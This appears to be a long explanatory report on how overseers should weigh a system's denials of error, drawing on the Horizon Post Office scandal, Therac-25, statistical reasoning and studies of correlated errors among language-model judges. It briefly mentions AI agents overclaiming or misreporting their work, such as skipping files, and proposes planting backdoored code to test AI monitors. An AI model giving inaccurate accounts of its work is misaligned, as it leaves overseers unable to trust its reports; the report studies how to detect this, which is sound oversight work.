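Sub-postmasters run local branches of the UK Post Office, mostly as self-employed shopkeepers. From about 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, and many began to see shortfalls they could not explain. Horizon showed how much cash a branch should hold, and if the till held less, the Post Office usually required the sub-postmaster to pay the difference.

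Experts for both sides later agreed that Horizon did not generally alert sub-postmasters to its own bugs. Many who phoned the helpline recall being told that nobody else had the problem.

The Post Office treated the shortfalls as debts or thefts, and the courts mostly agreed. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) reports more than 900 convictions. In many of these cases nobody had investigated the system. A judgment reproduced in the Post Office Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation* deals with Pamela Stubbs, whose MP had obtained a promise of "a full investigation" into her losses. As far as the judge could tell, the investigation had consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

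A group of 555 sub-postmasters eventually sued, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled on the Horizon system in the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). He found that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that its successor also contained significant bugs. Errors in Horizon had created shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu's staff had also been able to change a branch's records without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who acted for the sub-postmasters, draw a lesson for litigants about advancing a realistic case in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*. The judge was harsher, comparing the Post Office's position to maintaining that the earth is flat.

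One of the bugs could make an honest person appear to owe money. In 2015 a sub-postmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 four times. Her branch now seemed to be missing £24,000. When Fujitsu searched its records, it found 112 similar events over five years that nobody at the company had noticed.

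### The presumption that a computer was working

English law made these cases harder to contest. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its output. According to the Law Gazette, the head of the Post Office's criminal law division wrote to the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law, in 1995 to complain that this was "somewhat onerous" and ask for a presumption that the machine was in working order. The Commission recommended repeal in 1997. Since the repeal took effect, courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not.

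A defendant can rebut the presumption. The EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that if there is evidence that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it has to prove that it was sound. Such evidence is hard to get. A sub-postmaster could testify that money had disappeared, but a thief could say the same, and the error logs that might have supported the sub-postmaster's account belonged to Fujitsu.

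Lee Castleton was in this position in a 2007 civil case. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he represented himself because he could not afford a lawyer. The figures in his weekly accounts came from Horizon, but the judge held that Castleton had vouched for the accounts by signing them and so had to prove them wrong. He lost, and the court ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000.

Reform has been slow. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists sent the government *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, published by IALS, which proposed that a party relying on a computer disclose the computer's known defects at the start. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to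 the Victims and Courts Bill that would abolish the presumption. She withdrew it because the minister preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft on 1 May 2026 and sent it to ministers, who were to consult the peers who had spoken. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, describe the draft as promoting compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of those sections expressly preserves the presumption for mechanical devices, so the draft seems unlikely to abolish that presumption. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly came into force in October and did not amend the part on hearsay, where such a change would naturally go.

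The committee worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. That is a fair objection to the old section 69, since most prosecutions now involve some computer output and few defendants dispute it. It is a weaker objection to Chakrabarti's amendment, which would have admitted computer evidence without proof if nobody challenged it. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that France, Germany and India all have stricter requirements for computer evidence than England does, and that their criminal courts still function.

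The government also argues, according to DIGIT, that deliberate failures to examine and disclose the evidence, more than the presumption, kept the sub-postmasters from challenging Horizon effectively. This is largely right about what happened, but it is a weak defence of the presumption, which gives prosecutors good reason not to produce the error logs they would need if they had to prove that the system worked. In the same debate, which Parallel Parliament also records, Baroness Kidron asked how someone could contest a glitch without access to the system that produced it.

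American courts are considering a similar problem. A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would set a reliability standard for some machine-generated evidence. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (May 2026), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action on the rule for now and planned further study.

### Why the denials carried so much weight

The three systems had little in common technically, but in each case the evidence that the system was working correctly could not have revealed the fault.

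| | Evidence of "no error" | What it could not reveal | What exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Dose display; a day of test runs | A dose too strong for the sensors; an error that needed fast typing | The operator's memory of her keystrokes |
| Qantas 72 | Data marked valid; later tests of the unit | Accurate data with the wrong label; a rare trigger | The flight recorder |
| Horizon | Branch accounts; Fujitsu's assurances | Transactions that the software itself had duplicated or altered | Fujitsu's internal error logs |

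A passed check is evidence only about the faults it could have detected. *The Therac-25 Incidents* points out that the Therac-25's first safety analysis left out the software, even though the machine relied almost entirely on software for safety. The older Therac-20 had the same editing error, but it also had separate hardware that cut off the beam, so the error only blew fuses. AECL had removed that hardware from the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

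Software can also pass every check when the checks share its mistake. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors, and that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omitting a situation that nobody thought of. A program can meet a faulty requirement, just as an AI agent's work can pass a test that the agent based on its own misreading of the task.

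People then counted the same report of no error several times. At Tyler, the hospital had a low dose reading, a day of clean tests and the opinion of the manufacturer's engineers that an overdose was impossible. These were not three independent pieces of evidence, because the reading came from sensors that the overdose had disabled and the engineers' opinion rested on their confidence in the machine. Castleton signed a copy of Horizon's figures, and the court treated his signature as his own confirmation of them. An overseer makes the same mistake by counting an AI agent's closing summary, its assurance that the summary is right and its later account of the work as independent evidence.

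The people who doubted the machine also had the least information. The hospital in Tyler did not know about the accident in Ontario. Each sub-postmaster saw one branch, while Fujitsu could search all of them, as it did after Dalmellington. A user who complains about an AI agent is in much the same position, because the company running it can see whether other users have reported the same problem and the user cannot.

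The Post Office had not entirely abandoned its approach by 2026. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon, although the government had already agreed to compensate Capture's users.

### When the person is wrong

These cases are famous because the people turned out to be right, so we can't use them to estimate how often complaints against machines are justified. Many complaints have been unjustified. In 2010 the US road safety regulator examined the data recorders of 58 Toyotas whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration. In 35 of them, the recorder showed that the driver had not braked. The most likely explanation for many of these crashes is that the drivers pressed the wrong pedal, though most were presumably sincere in their reports.

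Questioning can also change what people remember. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked another 50 the same question with the word "hit". A week later, 16 students in the "smashed into" group and 7 in the "hit" group remembered broken glass, though the film showed none.

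Horizon was not to blame for every shortfall, either. In 2021 the Court of Appeal considered 42 of the convictions. It quashed 39 and upheld the three in which the prosecution's case had not depended on Horizon's figures. Operators' mistakes also contributed to some of the machines' errors. The operator at Tyler had typed the wrong letter, and the sub-postmistress at Dalmellington had pressed a key too many times. But correcting a typing mistake is a normal part of using a computer, and nothing either woman did should have been dangerous.

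People in all three cases were much better at reporting what had happened to them than at explaining it. The patient at Tyler did feel something strike his back, but his comparison with an electric shock sent the engineers looking for an electrical fault that did not exist. Sub-postmasters were right that their accounts were wrong but usually did not know why. An overseer should therefore record what a person saw in that person's own words, before anyone suggests a cause, and should not dismiss the observation if the explanation proves wrong.

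Human error is a good reason to check a complaint. It does not justify presuming that the machine was right, because the Toyota drivers were not shown to be wrong by the car's reputation or by the manufacturer's assurances. Investigators had a recording of the brakes. (The recorder was part of the car, so that evidence depends on its having worked independently of whatever might have failed.)

### Records that can contradict an AI agent

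Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and a supplier complains that it received only half of what it was owed. The agent replies that it paid in full. The agent's account cannot settle the dispute, and neither can a correct test payment by a fresh copy of the agent.

The company needs a log that the agent did not write and cannot change. The software that carries out the agent's commands can record each one and the response, and the bank will have its own record of the money it moved. OverclaimBench used such a record to catch agents that had skipped files.

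Such a log must also cover wherever the error could have occurred. If it records every command sent to the bank and shows a single payment of half the amount, it refutes the agent's report of no error. If it shows one payment of the full amount, the agent sent the right instruction, but the money may still have failed to arrive. If the agent could also have cancelled the payment through a second system that keeps no log, the dispute remains unconfirmed whatever the first log shows.

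Overseers also need a record of the system's state at the time. Hager could investigate the second accident at Tyler partly because he stopped using the machine immediately. With an AI agent, somebody has to save that state, including the account balances and the agent's permissions, before the agent does any more work. This is especially important before anyone asks the agent to fix the problem, because the fix may destroy the evidence for the complaint.

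The exact inputs also matter, including their timing and any corrections. AECL's engineers entered the same prescription as the operator, but did not trigger the fault until they typed it at the same speed. A record showing only the final prescription would have left out the edit from "x" to "e". Many AI agents accept new instructions while they are working, so a transcript that shows only the final version of the request could omit the interruption that caused the error.

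People outside the supplier also need to be able to read these records. Fujitsu held audit data on Horizon transactions, but sub-postmasters could not consult it themselves, and its contract limited how many extracts the Post Office could get without paying extra. Whoever investigates a complaint about an AI agent should be able to get the logs without the supplier's consent, and so should the person complaining, as far as other people's privacy allows. Both also need to know about similar complaints.

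Companies will want to delete the records eventually, because storage costs money and the records may contain private data. That is reasonable if they keep them for longer than people usually take to notice an error. But a company that kept no record should not win the dispute because the supplier cannot produce one. The company chose the system and could have logged the payment at little cost, whereas the supplier had no way to do so. The company should therefore have to show that the agent paid in full.

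## How far should a report or a denial change an overseer's belief?

Often nobody has kept a log that could settle the dispute, and the overseer has to decide how far to believe a report that nobody may ever confirm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that there is a fault with the chance that there is none. If 10 per cent of jobs contain a fault, the odds of one are 10 to 90, or 0.11. A report changes the odds as follows:

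odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of such a report if there is a fault ÷ chance of such a report if there is none)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If a system reports faults just as often in sound work as in faulty work, the ratio is 1 and its reports should not change an overseer's belief. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 0.11 give 0.11 ÷ 1.11, which is 10 per cent again.

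### What an alarm or a pass is worth

On average, the ten terminal agents that Luo and colleagues tested flagged 61.43 per cent of their wrong solutions and passed 90.25 per cent of their correct ones. Leaving aside the few checks that gave no usable result, they also flagged 9.75 per cent of correct solutions and passed 38.57 per cent of wrong ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is wrong by about 6.3 (61.43 ÷ 9.75), and a pass multiplies the odds that it is correct by about 2.3 (90.25 ÷ 38.57).

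| Share of solutions wrong beforehand | Chance of a fault after an alarm | Chance the work is correct after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (the average in the tests) | 93% | 52% |
| 30% | 73% | 85% |
| 10% | 41% | 95% |
| 2% | 11% | 99% |

These multipliers come from averages across ten models, so they don't describe any particular agent. Calculated separately for each model, the multiplier for an alarm ranges from 5.3 to 9.4 and the one for a pass from 1.8 to 3.1. The agents differed much more in how often they were wrong. Alarm precision was 98.7 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, and 85.5 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, mostly because Qwen's first solutions were wrong 88 per cent of the time and Opus's 51 per cent. If Opus had been wrong as often as Qwen, the same checks would have given it an alarm precision of about 98 per cent, so Qwen's higher precision doesn't show that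 it judges its own errors better. An overseer who has to rely on somebody else's tests should therefore use their multipliers but estimate locally how often the work is wrong.

Built-in tests usually start from lower odds. In Ungar's example, 3 per cent of units are faulty, the test detects 95 per cent of faults, and 10 per cent of sound units fail it. A failed test multiplies the odds of a fault by 9.5, but this raises the probability only from 3 to 23 per cent. Ungar also describes the 10 per cent as the share of units diagnosed as faulty that are really good. Under that other meaning of "false alarm rate", 90 per cent of the units that fail the test would be faulty, instead of 23 per cent.

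### A retest that finds nothing

When an overseer retests the work and finds no fault, the same rule applies. Let p be the chance of a fault before the retest and c the share of such faults that the test would reveal. If sound work always passes, a clean result can come about because there is a fault and the test missed it, with probability p(1 − c), or because there is no fault, with probability 1 − p. The chance that a fault remains is

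p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + 1 − p]

For p = 0.7 and c = 0.6, this is 0.28 ÷ 0.58, or about 48 per cent, so an overseer who closed such cases as "no fault" would be wrong nearly half the time. A test that revealed 90 per cent of the faults would lower the chance of a fault to 19 per cent, and one that revealed 99 per cent would lower it to 2 per cent.

Repeating the same test works if each run is a fresh chance to catch the fault, but some faults may never appear under the test conditions. The next table compares the two situations, starting from p = 0.7. A single test reveals 60 per cent of faults in both columns, but in the right-hand column 30 per cent of faults cannot appear under the test conditions.

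| Clean tests in a row | Every fault can appear | 30% of faults cannot appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 27% | 42% |
| 3 | 13% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 41% |

In the right-hand column, the first run provides nearly all the evidence the test can give. The engineers who spent a day running the Therac-25 without typing fast enough got even less evidence, because none of their runs could have triggered the fault.

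The search for an Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 shows how much depends on c. The aircraft's two flight recorders each carried an acoustic beacon, and ships listened for 31 days without hearing either. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how analysts later calculated how much that silence should lower the probability that the wreck was in the area the ships had covered. They put the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 90 per cent and the chance of a beacon surviving the crash at 80 per cent. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92 per cent chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons were so close together that they would survive or fail as a pair, the chance was only 72 per cent. The analysts used a weighted average of 77 per cent. For each place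 the ships had covered, they multiplied the probability that the wreck was there by 0.23, then rescaled the map so that the probabilities again added up to 1.

Even that was too much faith in the search, because the wreck lay in an area the ships had covered thoroughly and both beacons had apparently failed. The analysts doubted the beacons and drew a second map assuming neither had worked, which gave the true location a high probability. Searchers found the wreck in 2011 after a week of searching. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that they would not have found it if they had treated the area as cleared.

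Stone and colleagues handled an earlier failure more cautiously. Aircraft had looked for floating debris for almost six days before finding any, which seemed too long for a search working properly, so the analysts allowed a 70 per cent chance that this search had been ineffective for reasons they did not know. An overseer can make the same allowance for a retest. Suppose the retest reveals 95 per cent of faults when run correctly, but there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody ran it on the wrong version of the software, where it could reveal none. The chance of missing a fault is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or about 34 per cent, and a clean result lowers p only from 70 to 44 per cent.

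### A run of unconfirmed reports

A system may also repeat its report. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential test, a method for deciding when such evidence is enough. It multiplies the likelihood ratios together as results arrive and stops when the product crosses an upper or lower limit.

Suppose a unit with an intermittent fault triggers a warning on 30 per cent of flights and a sound unit on 5 per cent. Each warning multiplies the likelihood ratio for a fault by 6, and each quiet flight multiplies it by 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74. If the overseer accepts a 5 per cent risk of removing a sound unit and a 10 per cent risk of clearing a faulty one, Wald's limits are approximately 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 for removal and 0.10 ÷ 0.95 = 0.105 for clearance. A warning, a quiet flight and a second warning bring the ratio to about 27, so the overseer removes the unit even though nobody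 has confirmed either warning. Eight quiet flights in a row bring it to 0.09, and the overseer clears the unit.

The limits do not account for how common faults are, so an overseer should still multiply the product by the starting odds. If only 1 per cent of units are faulty, a product of 27 raises the chance of a fault to just 21 per cent.

A workshop that records each warning separately as "no fault found" never does this calculation. The F-16 radar unit described earlier produced fault indications on 41 of 117 flights, and at the rates in this example the product would have 22 digits. That figure is unrealistically large because it assumes that every warning is independent of the others. A sound unit may have a lasting cause of false warnings, such as a badly placed sensor. The table shows what happens if 5 per cent of sound units have such a cause and give warnings as often as faulty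 ones do.

| Warnings on consecutive flights | Product if warnings are independent | Product if 5% of sound units have a lasting cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 36 | 13 |
| 3 | 216 | 18 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 19.7 |

The right-hand column can never exceed 20, however many warnings arrive. Starting from a 10 per cent chance of a fault, four warnings would raise it to 99 per cent if they were independent, but only to 69 per cent with the lasting cause. Most of the remaining 31 per cent is the chance that the unit is sound and something keeps setting off the warning. The chance that all four were unrelated flukes is below 1 per cent, so something almost certainly needs repair, even if the unit is sound.

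The same limit applies to an AI agent that keeps repeating a report because it has misread its instructions, so the tenth report adds almost no evidence beyond the third.

### The overseer's own error rates

In many disputes the overseer's check is a person inspecting the work. People have detection rates too, so the same arithmetic applies. Suppose an agent's check raises an alarm that multiplies the odds of a fault by 6.3, and a person then examines the work and finds nothing. If the person would notice a real fault with probability h and never sees faults in sound work, the clean inspection multiplies the odds by 1 − h. Together the two findings multiply the odds by 6.3 × (1 − h), so if h is below 84 per cent, a fault is more likely after both findings than it was before either.

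An alarm alone raises a 10 per cent probability to 41 per cent, and a clean inspection can only lower that, so the probability stays below 50 per cent.

Few inspections find 84 per cent of faults. *Keep calm and carry on* describes experiments in which peer reviewers found, on average, between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors that researchers had planted in papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites another trial, in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors and 68 per cent failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. If h is 30 per cent, an inspection that finds nothing lowers the chance of a fault only from 41 to 33 per cent. There are two reasons to set h higher in a dispute. Overseers usually know what the system has reported and where to look, whereas the reviewers had to search a whole paper, and the faults an agent can detect may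 also be the easier ones. How much higher h should be has to be measured.

The overseer's confidence is a poor substitute for that measurement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) explains that a defect is silent in this type of experiment when the code breaks a less obvious requirement, or fails on an unusual input, but passes every check the participant can see. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy.

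How far a denial should lower an overseer's belief depends heavily on how thoroughly the system checked. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 review drafts that each contained one wrong figure. It caught 32 per cent of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48 per cent with three lookups and all of them with nine. A clean review after one lookup should therefore multiply the odds of an error by 0.68, and one after nine lookups should bring them close to zero. There were only 25 faulty drafts at each level of effort, so even a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of about 11 per cent. If a report gives only "checked, nothing found", the overseer can't tell how thorough the check was or how far to lower the odds.

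Breast screening provides many real disputes of this kind. In a German study by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists first read the images without any warning from the AI. If a radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the AI rated the images highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, and 204 of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. At least 9 per cent of all the alerts were therefore right, compared with a cancer rate of 0.6 per cent among all the women screened, so the alerts were well worth a second look even if the rest were wrong. The true share may be higher, because the count leaves out any cancers behind the alerts that radiologists rejected.

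A smaller German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), provides enough figures to test the arithmetic. Two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 15,356 women, 115 of whom turned out to have cancer. The AI flagged 102 of these 115 women and 1,121 of the women without a cancer diagnosis, so a flag from the AI multiplied the odds of cancer by about 12. The average radiologist flagged 88 of the women with cancer and 799 of those without a diagnosis, so a negative reading by one radiologist multiplied the odds by about 0.25. If their errors are independent, the odds of cancer triple when the AI flags a woman and one radiologist does not.

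Clean readings by both radiologists multiply the odds of cancer by about 0.095, which nearly cancels the factor of 12 from the AI's flag. The expected cancer rate among women flagged only by the AI is therefore 0.9 per cent. The actual rate was 1.2 per cent (10 of 861), compared with 0.75 per cent among all the women. The AI's report thus outweighed one radiologist's clean reading and roughly balanced two. Nobody could count cancers that all three readers missed, so the detection rates for all three are somewhat too high.

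### When nobody knows how often the system is wrong

All of this requires a starting probability, but nobody has observed a new AI system for long enough to establish one, and the next version may behave differently. If an overseer guesses the starting probability, Bayes' rule gives a number that looks precise but is still a guess.

One reply is to use a range. If an overseer thinks that between 2 and 30 per cent of a new agent's jobs contain an error, an alarm with a multiplier of 6.3 puts the chance of a fault between 11 and 73 per cent. That range is wide, but an overseer who would investigate at anything above 10 per cent does not need to narrow it. If the decision would change within the range, the overseer knows that the agent's error rate needs to be measured more precisely.

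Ordinary maintenance records could not provide such numbers for the US Air Force's built-in tests, so Simpson, Bailey and colleagues planned to estimate detection from engineering and field tests (*Prediction and Analysis of Testability Attributes*, 1986).

An overseer can audit a random sample of an AI system's finished work to estimate its error rate. *PaperAnchor* (2026) did this with numbers that AI agents had added to or changed in 40 draft papers. Two audits agreed that 13 of 300 randomly chosen numbers were wrong and disagreed about another 9. The error rate in the sample was about 4 per cent, or up to 7 per cent if every disputed number was wrong. Allowing for sampling error, the range is roughly 2.5 to 11 per cent.

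The auditors also make mistakes. A person who recomputed the 13 agreed errors from the raw files passed six of them, three because of reliance on descriptive entries in a results file. In an earlier audit, AI auditors could read the recipes that went with the numbers. Auditors who rechecked the contested items without the recipes disagreed with 17 of the 40 recorded errors. People and AI also err in different places. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a comparison in which an agent and a human audit agreed on 86 per cent of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the rest found errors on both sides.

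An audit has to include work that the system passed. In the invented example of 1,000 jobs at the start of this report, the system raised 150 alarms, 60 of them correct, and passed 850 jobs. Checking only the alarms would miss the 40 faults among the passed jobs. A random audit of 85 passed jobs should find about four faults, which scales up to 40 and gives the correct detection rate of 60 per cent. But with only four faults found, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 79 per cent.

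Planting known faults is a quicker way to measure detection, because nobody has to search for faults that may be rare. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would therefore have given every system too high a score. Litvak did not measure false alarms. The main weakness of the method is that Litvak does not know how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

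Audits and planted faults work best together. *To Err Is Human* (2025) applied an AI checker to 60 published papers, and people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported. The checker also found 60 per cent of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. If it detects real mistakes at the same rate, the papers contained about 438 (263 ÷ 0.60), or seven per paper instead of the four it found. The detection rate varied between 54 and 67 per cent with the type of mistake, which puts the total between about 390 and 490.

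Overseers can test themselves in the same way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, among AI agents' work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Overseers could then measure h instead of guessing it.

Once an overseer knows a check's error rates, its alarms can also provide the missing starting probability. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In terms of alarms, it is

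share of jobs with a fault = (share that raise an alarm − f) ÷ (detection rate − f)

where f is the share of sound jobs that raise an alarm. If a terminal agent with the average rates raised alarms on 15 per cent of a company's jobs, the estimate would be (15 − 9.75) ÷ (61.43 − 9.75), or about 10 per cent.

The correction fails when the check can barely tell faulty work from sound work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction's denominator then becomes small and the result unstable. If the check caught 44 per cent of faulty jobs and raised false alarms on 37 per cent of sound ones, a change of one percentage point in the alarm rate would shift the estimate by 14 points. When a check never raises an alarm, the reported error rate is 0 per cent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that this sets no limit on the true rate without independent human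 data, which would show whether the check can detect anything.

Small samples can also mislead. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a second judge agreed with all 40 verdicts it re-examined, but that result is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 7 per cent. The second judge was also a model, so both judges may have made the same mistakes.

The rates also change, which is the harder part of the objection. Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past mammograms, but when researchers ran it at 12 live screening sites, the data had shifted enough that they had to reset its alarm threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. No single audit protects against this, so overseers have to keep planting faults and sampling work. Even then, they will notice only large changes quickly. If an agent normally catches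 12 of the 20 faults they plant each month, catching 6 is a clear warning, but catching 10 could easily be chance.

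## Can a second test or a second model settle the dispute?

An overseer who cannot settle a dispute from the evidence at hand can get a second opinion. If the two opinions conflict, at least one is wrong, but the overseer still does not know which. HAL's crew faced this problem when the twin computer on the ground disagreed with HAL.

Sometimes it is enough to know that two sources disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that work this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways used a pair of programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when their outputs differed. Both systems have a safe response to disagreement, so they can work without determining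 which program is right. An overseer who needs to know which source is right will usually want a third.

### What a majority vote assumes

In a majority vote, three sources examine the same job and the overseer accepts whatever at least two of them report. Suppose each source is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. The vote fails if exactly two are wrong or all three are:

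3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10 to 2.8 per cent. But some jobs may contain a trap, such as an ambiguous instruction, that misleads all three sources. If 5 per cent of jobs do, and each source errs independently on 5.3 per cent of the rest, each source is still wrong 10 per cent of the time overall.

| | Independent errors | Shared trap in 5% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
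| A single source is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

Adding more voters would never bring the second column below 5 per cent. An overseer who had tested each source separately could not tell which column applied, because the individual error rates are the same in both columns. The system also has to act on the result of the vote. On Qantas flight 72, the flight computers acted on false values from one of three units.

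### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have tried to make errors independent by having different people write the same program separately, a method called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more test cases and checked the results against those of another program that had already been tested on several million.

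The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Using two universities did not prevent this. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed every one of those tests too. Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson found nothing in the specification that would explain either error.

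Voting would still have helped a good deal. The published counts imply that three programs picked at random would have lacked a correct majority on about 37 tests in a million, a 19-fold improvement on the average program, which failed on about 700. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, later supported Knight and Leveson's caution. They argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail.

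### Different models, same mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply its cost. Language models have made it cheap enough that people are trying it again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Asking several models to check a disputed report is also cheap, but their errors overlap heavily.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, whichever company made them. This suggests that a second model's opinion may become less independent as models improve.

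When models make the same mistakes, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

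Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time.

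Those scores may be a little harsh on the models, because Kohli took the correct answer to be whichever one most of 100 people had chosen, and the sample included many items that had divided them. Mathematics has less room for such disagreement. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted only 2.3 per cent. No vote among these models could have found the right answer to those 17 problems. (A mistake in the answer key would look the same, and with so few cases it would not take many to change the result.)

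The overlap also extends to questions whose answers are not yet known. When models from three companies forecast 568 events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

It seems natural to choose a checker from a different company, but a more accurate one may help more. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

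both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues studied simple classifiers that read models' activations, and found that the average correlation between their errors was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. Those correlations would raise the 1 per cent to 4.2 and 3.3 per cent. Staying within one family but halving each checker's error rate would give 2.0 per cent. In the study's data, pairing classifiers from different families reduced the rate of shared errors from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one type of classifier and did not reduce it with another.

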